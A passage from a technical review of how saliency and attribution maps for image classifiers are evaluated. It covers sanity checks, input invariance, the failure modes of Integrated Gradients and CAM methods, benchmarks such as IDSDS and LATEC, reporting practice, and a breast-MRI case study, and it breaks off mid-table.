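The plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both checks. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM barely changed, however many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomised. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map. Both methods' maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which needs neither a network nor training data. After label shuffling, Guided Backpropagation changed visibly, but its maps still marked plausible parts of the digit.

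For Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient, the result of the randomisation test depends on whether the comparison keeps the signs of the scores. After several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomised, their maps still showed the outline of a bird, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score still resembled the original. The ranking by signed score lost all correlation with the original almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Both methods multiply a gradient by the pixel values, or by their difference from a reference image, so shapes in the image remain visible even when the gradient is random.

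### The dispute over the randomisation checks

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the result depends on the task. A trained network should rely on the digit in an MNIST image, and a random network may respond to it too, because the image contains nothing else. Similar maps from the two networks are then weak evidence about the method.

Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the right map differs from what a random network would give. In one, they joined two small ImageNet pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the picture from a fixed group of five classes determined the label. A ResNet-18 fine-tuned on these pairs reached an accuracy of about 77%. Guided Backpropagation marked only the relevant picture for this network. It marked both pictures for a random ResNet-18 and for one that had not been fine-tuned. In another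 task, the network had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing, and Guided Backpropagation again gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks. Yona and Greenfeld tested only this method and the plain gradient, and they show example maps rather than measurements.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticise the way people compare the maps. One common measure is the structural similarity index (SSIM). Let $a$ and $b$ be the scores of two maps in the same small region, with means $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ and standard deviations $s_a$ and $s_b$. Apart from small constants that prevent division by zero, the index is

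$$\text{SSIM}(a,b)\approx\frac{2\,\bar a\,\bar b}{\bar a^2+\bar b^2}\times\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(a,b)}{s_a^2+s_b^2}$$

where $\mathrm{cov}(a,b)$ is the covariance, which is positive when the two maps rise and fall together. If a method returns fresh random noise each time, the covariance is about zero and so is the index. Pure noise therefore gets close to the best possible result. Gradients of deep ReLU networks look a lot like noise, which may be part of the reason they do so well.

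Binder and colleagues also argue that a good map should keep some of its structure when the upper layers are randomised. The lower layers stay the same, and if they don't respond to a lake surface, no set of upper layers can. Strongly active units also tend to stay influential. Suppose one group of units is at least ten times as active as another group of the same size, and both feed into a unit through random weights. When the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group's total exceeds it at most about 3% of the time. In a ResNet, skip connections also carry signals around the randomised layers. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the 1,000 logits stayed clearly correlated with their old values.

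They conclude that the check can show whether randomisation affects a map at all, but can't be used to rank the methods that pass. Their own ranking also needs some caution. They point out that Guided Backpropagation and LRP beat the gradient and Integrated Gradients in a deletion test on three ImageNet networks, but the test used pictures with blurred patches pasted in, and the networks had never trained on such pictures. Five of the six researchers had also helped to introduce LRP.

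Neither reply fully defends Guided Backpropagation. The argument about lower layers doesn't apply once all the layers are random, and even then the method's maps hardly changed. The purpose-built tasks show that its maps can depend on the network, so the method isn't always independent of the model. But on ordinary photographs of single objects, its maps don't let a user tell a trained network from a random one. Integrated Gradients does better. According to Binder and colleagues, Sundararajan and Taly replied that it passes the test when the comparison keeps the signs. The signed rankings that Adebayo and colleagues measured support this.

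### Adding a constant to every picture

A map can also change when nothing about the network's behaviour does. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, built two networks for MNIST that do the same calculation on differently coded pictures. One reads pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the other reads the same pictures with values from −1 to 0. If a unit in the first layer computes $w\cdot x+b$, and $m$ is the constant added to every picture, the second network uses the bias $b-w\cdot m$ instead:

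$$w\cdot(x+m)+(b-w\cdot m)=w\cdot x+b$$

Everything after this step is identical, including the outputs and the gradients. Kindermans and colleagues argue that the maps should be identical too, a requirement they call input invariance.

Kindermans and colleagues tested whether maps stay the same when a constant is added to every picture and the network is adjusted to give the same outputs. The plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation passed, but Input×Gradient, LRP and Integrated Gradients with a reference of zeros did not. For example, if $f=2x$, a white pixel with the value 1 has an Input×Gradient score of 2. If the pictures are recoded so that white is 0, the function becomes $2x+2$ and the score is 0, although the output is still 2. Integrated Gradients gave identical maps when its reference was the darkest value in the data set, because that value shifts with the pictures. But when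 Kindermans and colleagues added a checkerboard to every picture instead of a single value, Integrated Gradients failed with every reference they tried, and the checkerboard showed up in its maps. For Input×Gradient, they could choose the added pattern so that a hand-drawn cat appeared in the map.

Integrated Gradients compares an image with a reference. If a checkerboard added to the image changes the map, adding the same checkerboard to the reference would restore it, so the failure is less damaging to the method than it looks. It comes from assuming that an array of zeros represents an empty image however the pixels are coded. After the usual rescaling of ImageNet pictures, for example, zero is the mean colour, not black. Guided Backpropagation passes the checkerboard test but fails the weight-randomisation check, so passing one does not guarantee passing the other.

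### Contributions that cancel

Integrated Gradients can also miss inputs that matter because of how it divides up the output. Cai and colleagues give the example

$$f(x_1,x_2)=(x_1-x_2)^2$$

at the point (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the reference. The gradient is $2(x_1-x_2)$ for the first input and $-2(x_1-x_2)$ for the second. On the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the two inputs are always equal, so both gradients are zero everywhere and both inputs score 0. Yet setting either input back to zero on its own changes the output from 0 to 1.

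Cai and colleagues suggest averaging over several paths that leave the straight line. That doesn't help here if the scores keep their signs. A path that raises $x_1$ first gives

$$\phi_1=\int_0^1 2t\,dt=1,\qquad \phi_2=\int_0^1 -2(1-t)\,dt=-1$$

and a path that raises $x_2$ first gives −1 and 1, so the average is again 0 for both. Adding random noise along the straight path also averages out to zero. The obstacle is completeness. The output is 0 at both ends, so the two scores must add up to 0, and any method that treats the two inputs alike must then give each of them 0. This includes Shapley values. Ignoring the signs on each path before averaging would reveal both inputs, but the scores would no longer add up to the change in output.

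Cai and colleagues use the example to explain a failure on a real network. Their test, KAFT-C, keeps the top-scored pixels and retrains only the last layer. Integrated Gradients did well on this test with a ResNet-50, but with a Swin transformer it was almost indistinguishable from a random ranking, whether they kept or removed the top pixels. A version of Integrated Gradients with noise along the path did better on Swin, so the test can detect useful maps on that network.

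Besides cancellation, the other cause they consider is saturation. If the output is flat along most of the path, evenly spaced steps mostly sample the flat part and may miss the short stretch where the output changes. Integrated Gradients then does little better than Input×Gradient, which uses the gradient only at the end of the path, and the two methods did perform similarly on the Swin transformer. Adding up the scores would be a simple way to distinguish the causes, since the total will differ from the change in output if there are too few steps but match it if the cause is cancellation. Integrated Gradients doesn't fail on all transformers. With a noise reference, it was one of the two best methods in IDSDS on ViT-B/16.

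### Class activation maps and regions the network can't see

Grad-CAM and its relatives, known as class activation maps or CAMs, have a different weakness. Using one weight for a whole feature map can give attribution to places that don't affect the output, as the DiFull grids of Rao and colleagues showed. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau measured this for eight such methods on a network whose output doesn't depend on the bottom of the picture. The network resembles VGG-16, but they fixed at zero all the weights that connect the lower 9 of the 14 rows of the last feature maps to the next layer. Units in the upper rows still respond to a wide area of the picture, so only the bottom 54 of the 224 rows of pixels can't affect the output. The network labelled 66.5% of ImageNet's evaluation images correctly, compared with 71.5% for the same network without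 the restriction.

They then made pictures with two objects of the same class, one above the other, and placed the lower one in the unseen strip. Their measure divides the size of the map in the strip by the size of the whole map, where size is the square root of the sum of squared scores. These results are averages, multiplied by 100, for pictures made by combining ImageNet photographs.

| Method | Activity in the unseen strip |
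|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 |

Any score above zero is an error, but the scores aren't percentages of the total attribution. A uniform map would score $\sqrt{54/224}$, or 49 on this scale, so most of the methods mark the strip less strongly than the rest of the image. HiResCAM avoids the error by multiplying the gradient and the feature map position by position before summing. The gradient is zero wherever the network doesn't use the feature map, so the product is zero there too.

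Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that Grad-CAM's expected scores in the unseen part are positive wherever the picture isn't black, but only for a simple network with random weights and more than 20 feature maps. The experiment matters more because it shows the fault in a trained network. Its result applies to networks like VGG-16, whose later layers treat each position separately. An ordinary ResNet-50 averages each feature map over all positions before the last layer, so the gradient is the same at every position in a feature map, and HiResCAM and Grad-CAM give the same map.

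### Gradients that mark where an object could have been

The plain gradient passed both randomisation checks and met the input invariance requirement, but it can still mark parts of a picture that played no role in the prediction. Shah and colleagues showed this with BlockMNIST, a dataset in which each picture has two blocks stacked in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the label, and the other contains a square pattern that appears in every picture and is unrelated to the label.

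Shah and colleagues' networks labelled 99.99% of test pictures correctly, and blacking out the square pattern changed almost no predictions. Yet the gradients of a standard ResNet-18 and of a fully connected network marked both the digit and the pattern. When the digit was always at the top, the gradients marked only the digit. Shah and colleagues therefore suggest that the gradient for one picture also marks places where the digit appears in other pictures, which they call feature leakage.

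In a simplified version, each example has ten numbers. One of the first five, chosen at random, is 1 or −1 and gives the label, and the other nine are zero. Shah and colleagues prove that, for one type of network with a single very wide hidden layer, there is an ideal solution whose gradient has the same size at each of the first five positions and is zero at the other five. Trained networks with 10,000 hidden units behaved the same way.

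The gradient correctly measures how the output would change if an input changed slightly, and a trace of a digit in the empty position would change it. But it is a mistake to read the gradient as evidence for the prediction on this picture. Multiplying the gradient by the input fixes the problem in the ten-number example, because the other positions hold zeros. It would not remove the square pattern in BlockMNIST, because that pattern isn't blank. Standard ImageNet classifiers may well have the same problem, since objects in photographs can also appear almost anywhere and their backgrounds are rarely blank.

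Training networks to resist adversarial perturbations removed the leakage in BlockMNIST almost completely. The same training had also made the gradient's DiffROAR positive on photographs, and training against larger perturbations raised it further. It is still unclear why this works.

### What the impossibility theorem proves

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on methods that are complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Linear means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then a feature's score depends only on its own function.

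Suppose a user wants to know how the output behaves when one feature changes a little, for example whether it rises or falls. The user sees only the feature's score and applies any decision rule to it. Sensitivity and specificity are the rates at which the rule is right for each of the two answers, measured on the model where it does worst. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

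A coin toss, with a rate of one half for each, already reaches this limit.

The proof finds two models that behave differently near the input but get the same score. Here is a pair with one feature, the input 2 and the reference 0:

- Model A returns $x-2$ for $x\ge1$, and −1 below that.
- Model B returns $2-x$ for $x\ge1$, and $2x-1$ below that.

A and B both return 0 at the input and −1 at the reference, so completeness gives the feature a score of 1 in both. Near the input, A rises and B falls.

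The theorem assumes that the reference lies outside the range of small changes that the user asks about, and that the set of possible models is rich enough to contain pairs like A and B. Neural networks easily meet the second condition. But the theorem concerns the worst case among all such networks, and training may seldom produce the bad pairs. It also concerns small changes, whereas a deletion test measures something closer to the effect of replacing a feature with its reference value. In the example, the score of 1 correctly gives how far the output falls after that replacement.

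Bilodeau and colleagues offer evidence that the problem isn't confined to rare cases. For a family of simple curves, $ax^n-x$ with a random $a$, they prove that the sign of the score differs from the sign of the slope at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and used attribution maps to predict whether raising a single pixel would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to that pixel. Integrated Gradients and SHAP performed close to chance. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which the theorem doesn't cover, did too, although they sometimes did much better on tabular data. This task is harder than ranking 16 large patches, where the better methods do beat chance, because a single pixel has a tiny effect on most image classifiers.

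Bilodeau and colleagues suggest testing directly whether a feature matters within some range, by trying random values of it and checking whether the network's output ever changes by more than a set amount. If a tenth of the values would reveal such a change, 22 tries have a 90% chance of finding one. The number of tries needed grows exponentially with the number of features. For ten pixels and a network whose output can't change too abruptly, they estimate that the test would take about 20,000 runs.

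### Depth, bias terms and transformers

Hesse and colleagues also used IDSDS to compare networks. For each network, the table shows the per cent accuracy after fine-tuning, the points of accuracy lost when the most damaging patch is missing, and how most attribution methods score relative to ResNet-50.

| Network | Accuracy | Lost to the worst patch | IDSDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 70.55 | 27.1 | Higher |
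| ResNet-50 without batch normalisation | 75.14 | 25.8 | Higher |
| VGG-16 | 72.07 | 25.8 | Higher |
| ResNet-50 without batch normalisation or bias terms | 73.28 | 25.2 | Higher |
| ResNet-50 | 76.92 | 23.0 | |
| ResNet-101 | 77.90 | 22.0 | Lower |
| ResNet-152 | 78.78 | 21.3 | Lower |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 78.47 | 20.8 | Lower |
| ViT-B/16 | 82.74 | 18.2 | Lower |

Deeper and wider networks got lower scores, and ViT-B/16 did worse than both VGG-16 and ResNet-50. Hesse and colleagues read this as large-scale evidence for a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Gaining accuracy through extra depth lowered IDSDS more than gaining it through extra width. Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM tended to be the best methods on networks with high scores, while Integrated Gradients with a noise reference tended to be best on networks with low scores. Hesse and colleagues suggest that looking at the last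 layer may be enough in the simpler networks.

The third column of the table suggests another explanation. The networks with low scores also lose the least accuracy when a patch is missing. If a network can compensate for any one missing patch, its 16 logit drops may be too close together for any map to predict their order. A low score would then at least partly reflect redundancy in how the network uses the picture. Accuracy loss is only a rough guide to the size of the logit drops, so we can't choose between the two explanations from the table alone.

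The effect of bias terms has a clearer cause. A bias is a constant that a unit adds to its input, and it belongs to no pixel. Without biases, doubling every pixel value in a ReLU network doubles the logit, or in general

$$f(\alpha x)=\alpha f(x)\quad\text{for }\alpha>0$$

Without bias terms, the gradient is the same all along the path from a zero reference to the image, so Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients give identical attributions that add up exactly to the logit. Removing batch normalisation, which rescales and shifts the activity of each feature map, raised the score of every method, and removing the remaining biases raised almost all of them further. The improvement from removing batch normalisation alone was a new finding, and Hesse and colleagues don't know whether it comes from removing the shifts, which act like biases, or the normalisation itself. Depth, bias terms and batch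 normalisation had the same effects in VGG networks.

They also found that almost all methods score higher when they explain the logit rather than the probability. This is partly because IDSDS measures drops in the logit.

### How far BagNet's score follows from its design

Two networks designed to be explainable did better than any explanation method did on the standard ResNet-50. With its own maps, a B-cos ResNet-50 scored 0.314, and BagNet-33 scored 0.797.

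BagNet-33 looks at a picture through many small overlapping windows of 33 by 33 pixels. It computes class evidence for each window separately and averages it:

$$f_c(x)=\frac1J\sum_{j=1}^{J}e_j(x)$$

Here $e_j$ is the evidence for class $c$ in window $j$, and the map shows these values. Deleting a patch can only affect the windows that touch it. If the windows were the 16 patches of the test, and a grey window always gave the same evidence $g$, deleting patch $m$ would lower the logit by $(e_m-g)/16$. The drops would then have the same order as the map's scores, so IDSDS would be 1 whatever the network had learned.

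The real windows overlap the edges of the 56-pixel-wide patches. Only about 7% of the window positions that touch a patch in the middle of the picture lie completely inside the patch. A window that crosses the edge still contains part of the picture after the patch is deleted, and its evidence can change in ways the map doesn't show. This probably accounts for much of the gap between 0.797 and 1.

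Much of BagNet's score therefore follows from its design. Hesse and colleagues note that single-deletion tests assume a simplified model that treats each feature independently, and BagNet is close to such a model. The score is still meaningful, because a user who wants to know what will happen if a patch disappears can read the answer from BagNet's map. If a picture contains two goldfish, each adds its own evidence to the logit, so neither hides the other's contribution. The result also shows that IDSDS allows higher scores than the low ones standard networks get. But it doesn't show that the map explains what happens inside a window, where BagNet is an ordinary deep network.

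However, BagNet can't combine distant parts of a picture, and the off-the-shelf version is less accurate than ResNet-50, labeling 64.21% of ImageNet's evaluation images correctly against 76.12%. Fine-tuning raised BagNet's accuracy by 4.16 points, more than that of any other network in the comparison, so the fine-tuned copy, which scored 0.797, may differ more from its original than the others do from theirs.

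### B-cos networks and exact sums

B-cos networks give up far less accuracy. After fine-tuning, the B-cos ResNet-50 reached 75.81%, about one point below the standard version, so higher scores don't always require a large loss. In place of the usual weighted sum, each of its units computes

$$|\cos(x,w)|^{B-1}\,\hat w\cdot x$$

where $\hat w$ is the weight vector scaled to length 1 and $B$ is usually 2. The output is large only if the input points in nearly the same direction as the weights, so training pushes the weights to resemble the patterns they detect. For any one picture, the whole network amounts to a single weighted sum of the pixels, $f_c(x)=W(x)\cdot x$, and its map shows the terms of that sum.

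These terms add up exactly to the logit, yet the score was only 0.314, possibly because the weights $W(x)$ depend on the image, so removing a patch changes them. For example, $f=(x_1-x_2)^2+x_3$ equals 2 at the point (2, 1, 1) and is a weighted sum of its inputs, with weights $x_1-x_2$, $-(x_1-x_2)$ and 1.

| Input | Term in the sum | Drop when set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 2 | 0 |
| $x_2$ | −1 | −3 |
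| $x_3$ | 1 | 1 |

The terms correctly add up to 2, but they rank $x_1$ first, while deletion ranks $x_3$ first. BagNet avoids most of this problem because a change in one window does not affect the others.

### Maps made for transformers

*DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to ordinary vision transformers. It writes each layer as $F(X)=L(X)X+B$, where $L(X)$ depends on the input, as attention weights do, and $B$ is a constant. The gradient has two parts, one from the multiplication by $L(X)$ and one from how $L(X)$ changes with $X$. For $f(x)=x\cdot x$, with $L(x)=x$, the gradient is $2x$, and each part contributes $x$.

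DAVE drops the part that comes from changes in $L(X)$, because that part can amplify tiny differences between pictures. It then computes the remaining part for 50 copies of the picture, each with slight noise and a rotation of up to 20 degrees, turns the results back, averages them, and multiplies by the pixel values. The rotations suppress the grid pattern that the transformer's patches leave in many maps.

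Wróbel and colleagues compared the maps on a grid test and on the share of attribution inside a bounding box. DeiT III has the same basic design as ViT-B/16 but a different training recipe. The two LRP methods are versions for transformers. Values are percentages.

| Method | Grid, ViT-B/16 | Grid, DeiT III | Box, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE | 60.19 | 65.76 | 78.60 |
| AttnLRP | 58.40 | 53.84 | 60.75 |
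| Chefer-LRP | 54.98 | 52.27 | 80.82 |
| Integrated Gradients | 39.86 | 31.68 | 58.51 |
| Input×Gradient | 32.67 | 30.01 | 55.33 |

DAVE also beat the built-in maps of two B-cos transformers, by 4.33 points and 0.77 points on the grid test.

The box test measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, since the network may rely on the background. To test faithfulness, Wróbel and colleagues used an ordinary deletion test that removes the lowest-scored pixels first. DAVE kept the class probability highest on both ViT-B/16 and DeiT III. Transformers handle missing patches better than convolutional networks do, but these off-the-shelf networks had not been trained on such images. Trędowicz and colleagues at least used ROAD's interpolation when they tested SEAMS on transformers.

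A lead on the grid test may not carry over to an in-distribution test. Chefer-LRP is 15 points ahead of Integrated Gradients on ViT-B/16 in the table, but the two tied for first in IDSDS on the same architecture, with Integrated Gradients using a noise reference. DAVE leaves out how the attention weights respond to changes in the picture, which could matter if deleting a patch shifts the network's attention elsewhere. IDSDS could measure how much this omission lowers the quality of DAVE's explanations, since Hesse and colleagues have already fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 for it.

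## Choosing, running and reporting an evaluation

A published ranking of attribution methods can't replace a test on one's own classifier, because rankings change from network to network. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods on eight networks, from ResNet-50 to several recent kinds of transformer. Ten of the methods work on all eight networks, and their rankings had an average rank correlation of only 0.35 between pairs of networks. These rankings come from the pointing game, which measures plausibility, but the best method in IDSDS also depended on the network.

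Someone with a trained classifier and several candidate methods can work through seven steps:

1. Write down what people will use the map for.
2. Decide whether fine-tuning the network is acceptable.
3. Choose the test.
4. Fix the patch size, the fill and the treatment of signs before looking at any scores.
5. Add controls that ignore the network.
6. Repeat the test over many images and random seeds, and give the uncertainty.
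7. Run a second test of a different kind, and report where the two disagree.

### From the use of a map to a test

The intended use of an explanation determines which images to test, which output to measure and how fine the map must be. A radiologist who asks why a network called a scan malignant needs a map for "malignant". Testers who don't decide on the use first tend to rank maps that explain different things. Attention rollout, for example, combines a transformer's attention weights across its layers and gives the same map for every class. Grad-CAM gives a separate map for each class, so it has an advantage over attention rollout in any test that measures the probability of one class.

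Fine-tuning is safest when people will use the fine-tuned copy. The table lists a suggested test for each situation and a sign that the test is going wrong.

| Situation | Test | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning acceptable, large regions are enough | IDSDS | Outputs on intact images change more than after the same training without deletions |
| Fine-tuning acceptable, evidence probably redundant | Train on random deletions of many sizes, then delete several regions together | The copy often disagrees with the original on intact images |
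| Fixed transformer | Deletion test that drops patches | Random dropping pushes the labels towards a few classes |
| Fixed convolutional network, good inpainter available | Inpainted deletions | The output changes when the generator processes an image with nothing erased |
| Fixed convolutional network, no suitable inpainter | ROAD, with small fractions deleted | Accuracy falls quickly under random deletion |

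A tester can also check the network's output on the fill alone. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) did this for a picture of a dog and a cat, on which a ViT-B/16 gave "basenji" a logit of 8.14 and "Siamese cat" 7.59. When every patch was replaced with its own mean colour, the two logits were within 0.01 of each other. The fill therefore favours neither animal, but the resulting mosaic may still be out-of-distribution for the network.

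### Settings that can reverse a result

Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, show how much the treatment of signs matters. They scored maps for a ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet images by insertion area minus deletion area, using the same blurred fill for both. A random ranking should score about zero because its two areas are about equal.

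| Method | Pixels ranked by absolute score | Pixels ranked by positive score only |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.165 | 0.020 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.080 | 0.076 |
| Gradient | 0.021 | 0.004 |

SmoothGrad scores twice as high as Integrated Gradients in one column and about a quarter as high in the other. Someone who computed both columns but published only one could make either method look better. Nishankar and colleagues took absolute values of all maps, which treats the methods uniformly but discards any information in the signs.

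The fill has a similar effect. Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, compared 14 metrics on nine attribution methods and three dummy maps. They used 2,000 ImageNet images with a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16, and 2,000 CIFAR-10 images with another ResNet-50. For the faithfulness metrics on ImageNet, they tried four fills: black, white and two kinds of random value. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which, without ties, is

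$$\tau=\frac{p-q}{p+q}$$

where $p$ is the number of pairs of methods that two rankings put in the same order and $q$ the number they put in opposite orders. For pixel flipping, a version of the deletion test, τ between some fills was below 0.2, so at least 40% of the pairs changed places. For Selectivity, which deletes patches of 14 by 14 pixels, τ stayed above 0.85. Larger patches thus seem to help again, as they did for Wang and Wang.

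Stassin and colleagues recommend testing with several fills. Readers can see whether the results disagree only if the report gives them separately for each fill, since an average hides the disagreement. A tester who needs to try out settings can do so on a small set of images, then fix the settings and run the real test on different images.

### Controls that ignore the network

A random ranking is the minimum baseline, but its scattered pixels make it a weak one when the candidate maps are smooth. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) adds a map that always marks the centre of the image. On ViT-B/16, this map beat Grad-CAM++ on both deletion area (0.327 against 0.368, lower is better) and insertion area (0.625 against 0.564, higher is better). On DeiT-B/16, a transformer of the same design, Grad-CAM++ was slightly better on deletion but still worse on insertion.

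Controls also show when a test is too easy. In the pointing game of Nishankar and colleagues, Grad-CAM got a perfect score of 1.00 on a Swin transformer, but the boxes around the objects were so large that 61% of random points fell inside them. When they measured the share of attribution inside the object's exact outline, Grad-CAM scored 0.51, against 0.18 for a random map.

Stassin and colleagues included three dummy maps (random noise, a Sobel edge filter and a smooth blob in the centre) and expected a reliable faithfulness metric to rank them all near the bottom. No metric did so for every network and data set. Pixel flipping and Selectivity both ranked the random map highly on a ResNet-50, so Selectivity's stability across fills doesn't make it accurate. Another metric ranked the blob best on one data set and worst on the other. Expecting a low rank is fair for the random map but too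 strict for the edge filter and the blob, which often mark the subject of a photograph and may deserve to rank above a bad method.

A blank map is suited to tests that use the size of the scores, such as those with planted patches. In a deletion test all its pixels tie, and software often breaks ties row by row, so the test deletes a solid strip. Deleting compact regions at random positions provides the same kind of comparison by design.

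### How many images and seeds

All the methods see the same images, so the tester can take the difference $d$ between two methods on each image and give a 95% interval for its average over $n$ images:

$$\bar d\pm1.96\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt n}$$

where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences. Murphy and Shrestha give an interval of ±0.0076 for SmoothGrad's score of 0.165. With 100 images instead of 1,000 it would be about ±0.024.

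Testing more images doesn't reduce every kind of uncertainty. SmoothGrad and RISE give a slightly different map on each run, and every round of fine-tuning gives a different network. A tester needs to repeat each of these with several seeds, and report a tie if the order of two methods changes with the seed. Nishankar and colleagues used one seed and cut one faithfulness metric from 100 runs per image to 20 to save computation. They limit their conclusion about that metric to this configuration.

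### When metrics disagree

The largest study of disagreement is LATEC, a benchmark that Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*. It applies 17 attribution methods and 20 metrics to photographs, medical volumes and three-dimensional point clouds, for 7,560 combinations. Eleven of the metrics measure faithfulness, six measure robustness to small changes, and three measure the simplicity of the map. The image experiments used three data sets and three networks (a ResNet-50, an EfficientNet and a DeiT transformer). These are some of the methods' ranks on image data, from 1 to 17.

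| Method | Region perturbation | Pixel flipping | Deletion | Insertion | ROAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected Gradients | 8 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 6 | 10 | 14 | 5 | 12 |
| Input×Gradient | 7 | 7 | 5 | 8 | 15 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 9 | 2 | 8 | 10 | 17 |
| Occlusion | 3 | 16 | 15 | 12 | 8 |

The first three metrics all delete the top-ranked parts of the image and measure how the output changes. Yet occlusion ranks third on region perturbation and near the bottom on the other two, perhaps because region perturbation deletes squares, as occlusion does.

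Klein and colleagues then tested whether the metrics agree more than they would by chance. They used Levene's test, which compares variances, to check whether a method's ranks vary less than random ranks. For occlusion, Input×Gradient and two other methods, the ranks varied less in only about 27% of cases. Occlusion's ranks on the eleven faithfulness metrics have a standard deviation of about 5.1, compared with 4.9 for random ranks from 1 to 17. For Expected Gradients and two other methods related to Shapley values, the metrics agreed in a large majority of cases.

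LATEC's rankings mostly carried over from one network to another, which seems to contradict the newer study by Nishankar and colleagues. The main exceptions were class activation maps and LRP. Class activation maps also changed rank a great deal in the newer study, where Grad-CAM was at the top on ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 but last on a transformer with a simplified form of attention. The two studies also ranked methods by different qualities, so both results may be right.

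Klein and colleagues recommend using many metrics, ranking the methods on each, and reporting the spread of the ranks along with the average. Expected Gradients was the best starting point by this standard. The spread is useful, but averaging doesn't remove a fault that the metrics share, and most of the eleven faithfulness metrics alter images in ways the network never saw in training. LATEC also has no random control, so it can show which method ranks first but not whether that method is any good.

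### Testing the metrics themselves

Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, test metrics with a procedure called MetaQuantus. No one knows the correct score for a map, so they check whether a metric behaves sensibly when they add noise to the image or to the network's weights. If the noise is too weak to change the prediction, the metric's scores and its ranking of the methods should stay the same. If the noise is strong enough to change the predicted class, the scores should change and get worse. This gives four numbers between 0 and 1, which they average. For pixel flipping on ImageNet with noisy weights, the result is

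$$\frac{0.515+1.000+0.719+0.863}{4}=0.774$$

It was 0.623 with noisy images, which gave an overall score of 0.698. Faithfulness Correlation, which hides random sets of pixels and correlates the drop in output with the sum of those pixels' attribution scores, got 0.480.

Faithfulness Correlation was weakest at ranking methods consistently under weak noise. The ImageNet test compared three methods and counted how many kept their rank on each image. Shuffling three methods at random leaves one in place on average, for a score of 0.33. Faithfulness Correlation scored 0.33 and 0.34, so its ranking on a single image is about as unstable as a random shuffle.

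The first of the four numbers is harder to interpret. It is an average p-value from a test of whether weak noise shifted the scores. If the noise has no systematic effect, p-values average about 0.5, so even a sound metric will rarely get close to 1.

Hedström and colleagues stress that a reliable metric may not be valid. For example, pixel flipping was the better of their two faithfulness metrics, but it ranked random maps highly in experiments by Stassin and colleagues.

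### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for any study that uses attribution maps. The first three items cover the network and the exact output being explained, the size of the features and any processing of the map, and the reference image. The next four cover how the method treats absent features, its path or sampling scheme, the axioms it satisfies, and its approximation error and seeds. The last three require a randomisation check, at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability, and the known weaknesses that apply. An ordinary insertion or deletion score satisfies the ninth item's faithfulness requirement, so a study can complete the list without testing on in-distribution images. A tester should also report the fill, the patch size, the controls and the network's accuracy under random deletion.

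When two explanation methods disagree, the first step is to check that both explain the same output at the same level of detail. The next is to compare their reference images and their treatment of absent features, and to measure each method's approximation error against a longer run. The methods disagree about the network only if these choices match and approximation error doesn't explain the difference. The same procedure works for two tests that disagree, with the fill and the deletion order compared instead of the reference images.

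### A breast-MRI classifier

Poolpol and colleagues took most of these steps in their breast-MRI study. They used 1,022 scans of single breasts, each labelled as no lesion, benign or malignant, and set aside 116 for testing. Their network divides each scan into slices, processes each slice with a pretrained vision transformer, and combines the results with a second transformer. It labelled 57% of the test scans correctly. For malignant scans, its precision was 0.77 and its recall 0.53, so it missed nearly half of them.

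Poolpol and colleagues deleted patches in steps of 5% and compared four ways of doing so. Two filled the patches with "black" (−10) or "white" (10), on a scale where each scan has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The third filled them with the scan's own minimum brightness, and the fourth blocked them in the network's attention.

They conclude that the ranking depends strongly on how image regions are deleted. The evidence for this is thin among the top-ranked methods. Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout, a version of rollout that weights attention by the gradient for a class, had the lowest deletion areas under all four ways of deleting regions. Their areas never differed by more than 0.010, well within the 95% intervals. The better method's lead over the random control varied much more, from almost nothing with black to 0.08 with white and about twice that with minimum brightness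 or blocked attention. With black, even random deletion destroyed the prediction quickly, which left little room for a good map to do better.

With blocked attention, the random control had nearly equal areas under the deletion curve (0.512) and the insertion curve (0.505). The set-up therefore passes this check, which the plant-disease study failed.

Poolpol and colleagues also addressed the problem of maps that don't depend on the class. They averaged each gradient-based method's maps over the three classes to make a class-independent version, then compared these versions with the attention maps. The table gives deletion areas with blocked attention; lower areas are better.

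| Method | Map for one class | Map independent of class |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.336 | 0.475 |
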